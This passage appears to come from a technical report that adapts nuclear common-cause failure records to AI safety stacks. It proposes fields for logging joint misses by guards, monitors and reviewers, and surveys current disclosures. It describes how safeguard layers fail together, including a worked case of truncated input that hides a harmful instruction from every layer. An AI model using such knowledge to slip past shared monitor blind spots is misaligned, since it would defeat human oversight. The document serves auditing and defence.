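### How the nuclear industry records joint failures

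Tests supply rates, but they cover only the causes of failure their designers thought of. Nuclear regulators collect data on the other causes from operating plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2012) define two linked records for this data, one for a group of similar components and one for each event.

The group record supplies the denominators and contains the group's size, manufacturer, observation dates, test interval and number of independent failures. Analysts also have to state whether they counted the independent failures, used an average from similar plants or estimated them from a general failure rate. They must apply the same criteria to independent and joint failures, since defining one more loosely than the other would distort any beta.

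In the record of a joint failure, analysts code each exposed component as completely failed, degraded, incipient (an early fault that doesn't yet affect performance) or working. The American nuclear regulator assigns these the values 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

Cause and coupling factor have separate fields. When a failure has both an immediate and an underlying cause, the analyst codes the one the components shared. The cause codes include design, human actions, maintenance and abnormal environment. American analysts use the codes in *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007). Later work groups these into component, design, environment, human and other, with a code for unknown causes.

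For timing, the analyst enters when staff detected each component's fault and how long it had probably been there. If the duration is unknown, the analyst enters the time since the previous test. The impairments count as one event if they overlap within two inspection periods. The group record also shows whether staff staggered the tests or ran them one straight after the other, which helps analysts judge how close to simultaneous the failures were.

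The exchange deliberately records more than total failures. According to Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, it held 2,197 events in March 2026. Of these, 173 had disabled every component in the group, 267 had completely disabled at least two but not all, and the other 1,757 (80%) were less severe. A database limited to total failures would have left out 92% of the events.

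Those events came from 209,430 group-years, where a group-year is one group of components observed for one year. That is about one event per group per century, so no single country could learn much alone. The exchange has only ten events for digital control equipment, and Chatri and colleagues say the members intend to draw qualitative lessons from them for now.

Participation requires complete reporting, regardless of the number of failures. A country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 gets access to everyone's diesel data for those years, even if it runs few plants and had few events. This rule would suit AI developers, who might otherwise fear that the most candid company will look the least safe. Even a developer with no joint misses would contribute useful data by reporting how many cases its layers had judged.

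### A matching record for AI incidents

An AI version needs the same two records with different contents.

| Field | What to record for an AI stack |
|---|---|
| Layers | Version, instructions, threshold and written policy of each layer, and which model actually answered |
| Exposure | Cases handled, harmful cases found by sampling, and the cases that only one layer missed |
| Testing | Date of the last test in which every layer judged every case, and whether updates were staggered |
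| State of each layer | Missed, escalated, caught, or never asked, with the raw score if there is one |
| Timing | When the case arrived, when someone discovered the miss, and when the fault entered each layer |
| Discovery | Complaint, later layer, planted case, or random audit |
| Cause | Policy gap, cut-off input, wrong setting, misleading wording, unknown |
| Coupling factor | Model family, training examples, policy author, input path, settings file, or people |
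| Correction | What changed, in which layers, and the result on new cases |
| Scope | Whether the observation was complete, which traffic it came from, and what the developer left out and why |

The "never asked" code, which has no equivalent in the nuclear codes, keeps a human reviewer who never received a case from being counted as having approved it. The raw score matters because a monitor that rated a harmful action just below its blocking threshold is in a different state from one that rated it harmless. Recording the score captures that difference without inventing numbers such as 0.5 and 0.1.

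Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted the proposed scope field for audit evidence. Under their rule, a record with no declared scope can't support any conclusion beyond what was directly observed. For example, a log of joint misses from English-language traffic can't support conclusions about Portuguese traffic.

Suppose a gateway starts cutting long documents at a fixed length on March 1, and on March 20 a customer complains about a harmful instruction near the end of one. The guard and the monitor both read the shortened text and passed it, and no case went to the reviewer. The record would show two misses and one "never asked", with cut-off input as the cause and the shared input path as the coupling factor. The fault had existed for at most 19 days before the complaint. If the monitor had its own copy of the full document and caught the instruction, the guard's single miss would go into the independent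 count.

Timing works differently for AI safeguards because all the layers may judge one request within seconds. Analysts can group misses by the request they share, so they don't need an inspection period. Dates matter for lasting faults, such as a wrong threshold that someone copied from one layer to another.

Service records alone won't provide miss rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the stack misses 1% of those. Then one request in a million is a joint miss, and an auditor sampling at random would have to read about a million requests to find one. Auditing the requests that at least one layer scored as suspicious finds more joint misses, but it overlooks those that looked harmless to every layer. The rates therefore have to come from tests, and service records show whether those tests left out an important cause.

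### What developers and regulators disclose now

The most useful disclosures come from researchers. Yang published every layer's verdict on every case and, for the three Claude judges, the model that served each call, which is much more than most other disclosures provide.

| Disclosure | What it provides | Separate verdicts on the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Five layers on 1,119 actions | Yes |
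| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Seven safeguards, tested separately and together | Results for each pair on 800 prompts |
| Anthropic's coding study | A classifier and a tester on 1,053 commands | Yes, as counts |
| Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Two serious gaps in 226,000 attempts, as its main testing result | No, whole system |
| Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions | Harmful actions in 6.3% of manual and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions | No, whole arrangement |
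| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Date, reason for reporting, short description, whether use was internal | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers failed safeguards | Possibly, in the analysis |

A whole-stack result matters most to someone who only wants to know whether the stack holds. But two gaps in 226,000 attempts can't show whether a second classifier would have caught either one, so the result can't be used to fit a weight.

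Legal reports have a different limitation. California's law concerns critical safety incidents, so a harmful request that got past the guard but met a working monitor would normally go unreported. In the nuclear data, this would be roughly like recording the 173 total failures and losing the rest. The four items a California report must include don't cover which layers were present or what each one decided. The EU code comes closer, because developers who sign it agree to describe how safeguards failed or were circumvented, but they don't have to report how many cases each layer judged.

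A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs these fields if it multiplies the layers' miss rates or gives credit for having several layers. The reader then needs the joint counts and should reject the multiplication without them. If the developer argues from the results of a direct attack on the assembled stack, beta is unnecessary.

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish a table with each test showing how many harmful cases got past each combination of layers. Three layers have only eight combinations. The table would reveal no prompts or attack methods, but a developer might reasonably worry that it shows attackers which layer is weakest. Sharing it only with a regulator or a data exchange like the nuclear industry's would reduce that risk.

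### How long a fitted value lasts

The nuclear exchange takes 1.5 to 2 years to go from a first draft of its guidelines to exchanging data on a new type of component, and another two to four years to publish the final report. Pumps and valves change slowly enough for this schedule, but AI layers don't. A guard that its developer retrains every three months would go through 14 to 24 versions before the final report came out.

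The overlap between judges may stay similar from one version to the next even when their miss rates change. Yang's rerun with fixed versions suggests this, as does an older set of verdicts that Yang had replaced. Pairs of judges in the older set were worth 1.19 to 1.52 equivalent layers, close to the later results, although Sonnet missed only 38 harmful actions. All of this evidence comes from one stack and one set of cases.

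This suggests that the numbers should expire at different times. A developer could keep the weights while the layers are of the same general kind, check the limits whenever a new generation of models arrives, and remeasure each layer's miss rate after every change. The calibration record should list the exact versions, thresholds and policy it applies to, and it should lapse when the service switches to a different model, whether or not the switch is announced.

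Retesting after a change to one layer can take little work. If the developer replaces only the monitor, the guard's saved misses are still valid, so the developer has to run the new monitor only on those 185 cases and a sample of the rest. If the guard changes, its misses change too, and the developer has to rerun it on all 18,500 harmful cases. The rerun takes mostly computing time, but a human reviewer then has to judge the new misses.

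However, developers will want to train the next guard on saved misses, and once they do, those cases no longer show how the guard handles anything new. If each guard misses 1% of harmful cases, a developer who replaces the guard four times a year and uses fresh cases each time needs about 23,600 harmful cases a year for the 59-miss test alone. These must be separate, carefully labeled cases, not rewordings of last quarter's.
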